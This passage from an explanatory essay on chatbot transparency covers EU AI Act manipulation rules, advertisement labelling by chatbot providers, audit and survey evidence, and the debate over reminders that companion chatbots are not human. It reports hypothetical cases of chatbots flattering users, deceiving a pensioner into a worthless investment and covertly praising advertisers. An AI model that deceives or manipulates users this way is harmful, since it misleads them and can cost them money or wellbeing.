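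The law firm Freshfields describes one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a friend or relative. A truthful notice at the start of the call might prevent that deception, since the listener would know the voice was artificial. It would do much less about a savings chatbot that falsely warned a pensioner that their bank was about to collapse and persuaded them to move all their money into a worthless investment. The pensioner could lose the money even if they knew the speaker was a machine.

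The AI Act probably would not ban the Harbour reply. Flattery and an unsupported appeal to experts may be manipulative, but someone who puts £5,000 into a genuine savings account at a slightly poor rate has not obviously suffered significant harm. The Commission also says that incidental manipulation may fall outside the prohibition in some circumstances, which could exclude flattery that a model picked up in training. Many manipulative replies are therefore still legal under the Act, which does not require labels disclosing their tactics. Consumer law may cover some of them, though usually only after a regulator or customer notices a problem.

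### How chatbots mark advertisements

In January 2026, OpenAI published its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, before it began testing the advertisements in the United States. It said the advertisements would appear below the chatbot's answer, clearly labelled and visibly separated from it. Users would be able to dismiss an advertisement and find out why they were seeing it. OpenAI also said it wouldn't show advertisements to users it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

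In November 2024, the search company Perplexity tried a different format, in which advertisements appeared as suggested follow-up questions labelled "sponsored". If a user clicked on one, Perplexity's software wrote the answer, and the company said that advertisers could neither write nor edit it. Advertisers still influenced what the user asked next. Google's 2025 plans for AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine, allowed labelled advertisements below and within replies.

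These labels mark a block of paid material, so they are accurate only if nobody paid to influence the rest of the reply. A screenshot can show whether the label is there, but not whether the chatbot has instructions to praise advertisers elsewhere in the conversation. An auditor could test for this by asking the same questions with and without an advertiser's campaign running and comparing the answers, just as moving the Harbour commission to Northgate would test the savings chatbot.

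Paid-content labels have support even from some critics of chatbot regulation. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) recommends requiring disclosures of paid content but advises against relying on warning labels to teach users about harm. A paid-content label marks the specific recommendation a company paid for, whereas a general warning that chatbots can be harmful leaves a child or parent to work out which replies to worry about.

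### Evidence from compliance and public opinion

An audit can establish whether companies attach labels, but not whether the labels help users. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image generators before the EU's duties took effect. They found that 38 per cent had adequate machine-readable marking and 18 per cent had adequate visible labelling of deepfakes. These figures show that many providers still had changes to make, but they don't measure compliance with the law now in force and don't cover chatbots.

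Checking the notice on a chatbot would be simpler than checking a watermark. An auditor could open a new conversation, look for the notice, ask whether the chatbot is human and keep talking long enough to trigger any reminder. This test would not show whether ordinary users read the notice. A similar test for labels on purpose and sponsorship would reveal a missing label only if the auditor already knew about the payment.

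In a Pew Research Center survey of just over 5,000 American adults in June 2025, 76 per cent said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text, but 53 per cent had little or no confidence that they could. This is good evidence that people want provenance labels, though it doesn't show that the labels would protect them from persuasion. People may reasonably want to know who wrote something even if the answer wouldn't change their opinion of its argument.

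The state laws take effect at different times, which could provide better evidence about behaviour. Suppose the average session with a companion chatbot fell from 60 minutes to 54 in states whose laws took effect in 2027, and from 60 to 57 in states without such laws. Researchers could attribute about three minutes of the fall to the laws if use would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups of states. The comparison would fail if companies introduced the same notices nationwide.

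It would also be hard to separate the notices' effects from those of the laws' other requirements. All twelve states require companies to detect signs of suicidal thinking and direct users to help, and most add protections for minors. Even if the cause were clear, shorter sessions wouldn't necessarily mean less influence, since a user could follow just as much of the chatbot's advice in less time.

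### The dispute over reminders

Rules requiring companion chatbots to repeat that they aren't human are based on the assumption that users who remember this will become less dependent. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, challenged this assumption in a February 2026 commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Laestadius told The Independent that current evidence does not support the claim that reminders prevent attachment or manipulation. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. Campos-Castillo gave the example of people who open up because they believe a machine won't judge or tease them, or turn a whole school or workplace against them.

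A reminder may reassure someone like this and could even encourage them to reveal more. Other users may find it painful. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports the researchers' concern that a reminder could worsen the distress of someone who turned to a chatbot out of loneliness. In the most extreme cases, they warn, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts by emphasising that the user can never be with the companion in this world. They mention a young person who died by suicide and whose last message expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

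That case shows why the concern is serious, but it doesn't establish that reminders cause such deaths. The commentary argues for caution and further research, and the public radio station WUWM describes it as an opinion piece. Its claim that reminders may not prevent attachment has more support than its claim that they may cause harm. Ibrahim and colleagues' plain AI banner didn't significantly reduce people's trust in the chatbot or their wish to use it again. But participants had only a single conversation with the chatbot, and most had probably not formed a lasting attachment.

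An opinion article in Undark (2025) argues that a chatbot in an emotionally sensitive conversation should keep reminding the user that it is an AI with clear limits, instead of relying on a single notice at the start. The article appeared before the commentary, so it doesn't directly address the researchers' concern. It also proposes that when there are signs of self-harm, despair or psychosis, the chatbot should stop reinforcing delusions and direct the user to human help.

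The two positions may apply to different people. Someone who has come to believe that a chatbot is conscious, or is sending them secret messages, has lost sight of the fact that it is a machine, which a reminder would restate. A lonely person who already knows that their companion is a machine learns nothing from the reminder and may feel worse. The researchers think that the risk depends on what the conversation is about.

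Current rules don't resolve this difficulty. New York's reminder appears after three hours, whatever the user has just said. The European guidelines tie reminders to the situation, but recommend them for users in emotional distress and people who may become attached to AI companions, including some of the users the researchers worry about most. A company that followed the guidance would also need software to recognise distress, and that software could interrupt someone at a vulnerable moment or fail to detect their distress.

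The wording of a reminder might change how it affects users. A lonely person may not want to hear "You are talking to an AI", but a message that also offered to help them contact a friend or a crisis line would give them something to do. Campos-Castillo and Laestadius call for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them, according to Michigan State University (2026). A trial could randomly assign users to different wordings, with crisis support available to everyone.

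A trial would need to be extremely large to measure the worst outcomes. If one user in 10,000 had a severe crisis during the trial, researchers would need about 780,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 50 per cent increase in that rate. A smaller trial could measure distress or loneliness the following day, but it couldn't rule out rare, serious harms.
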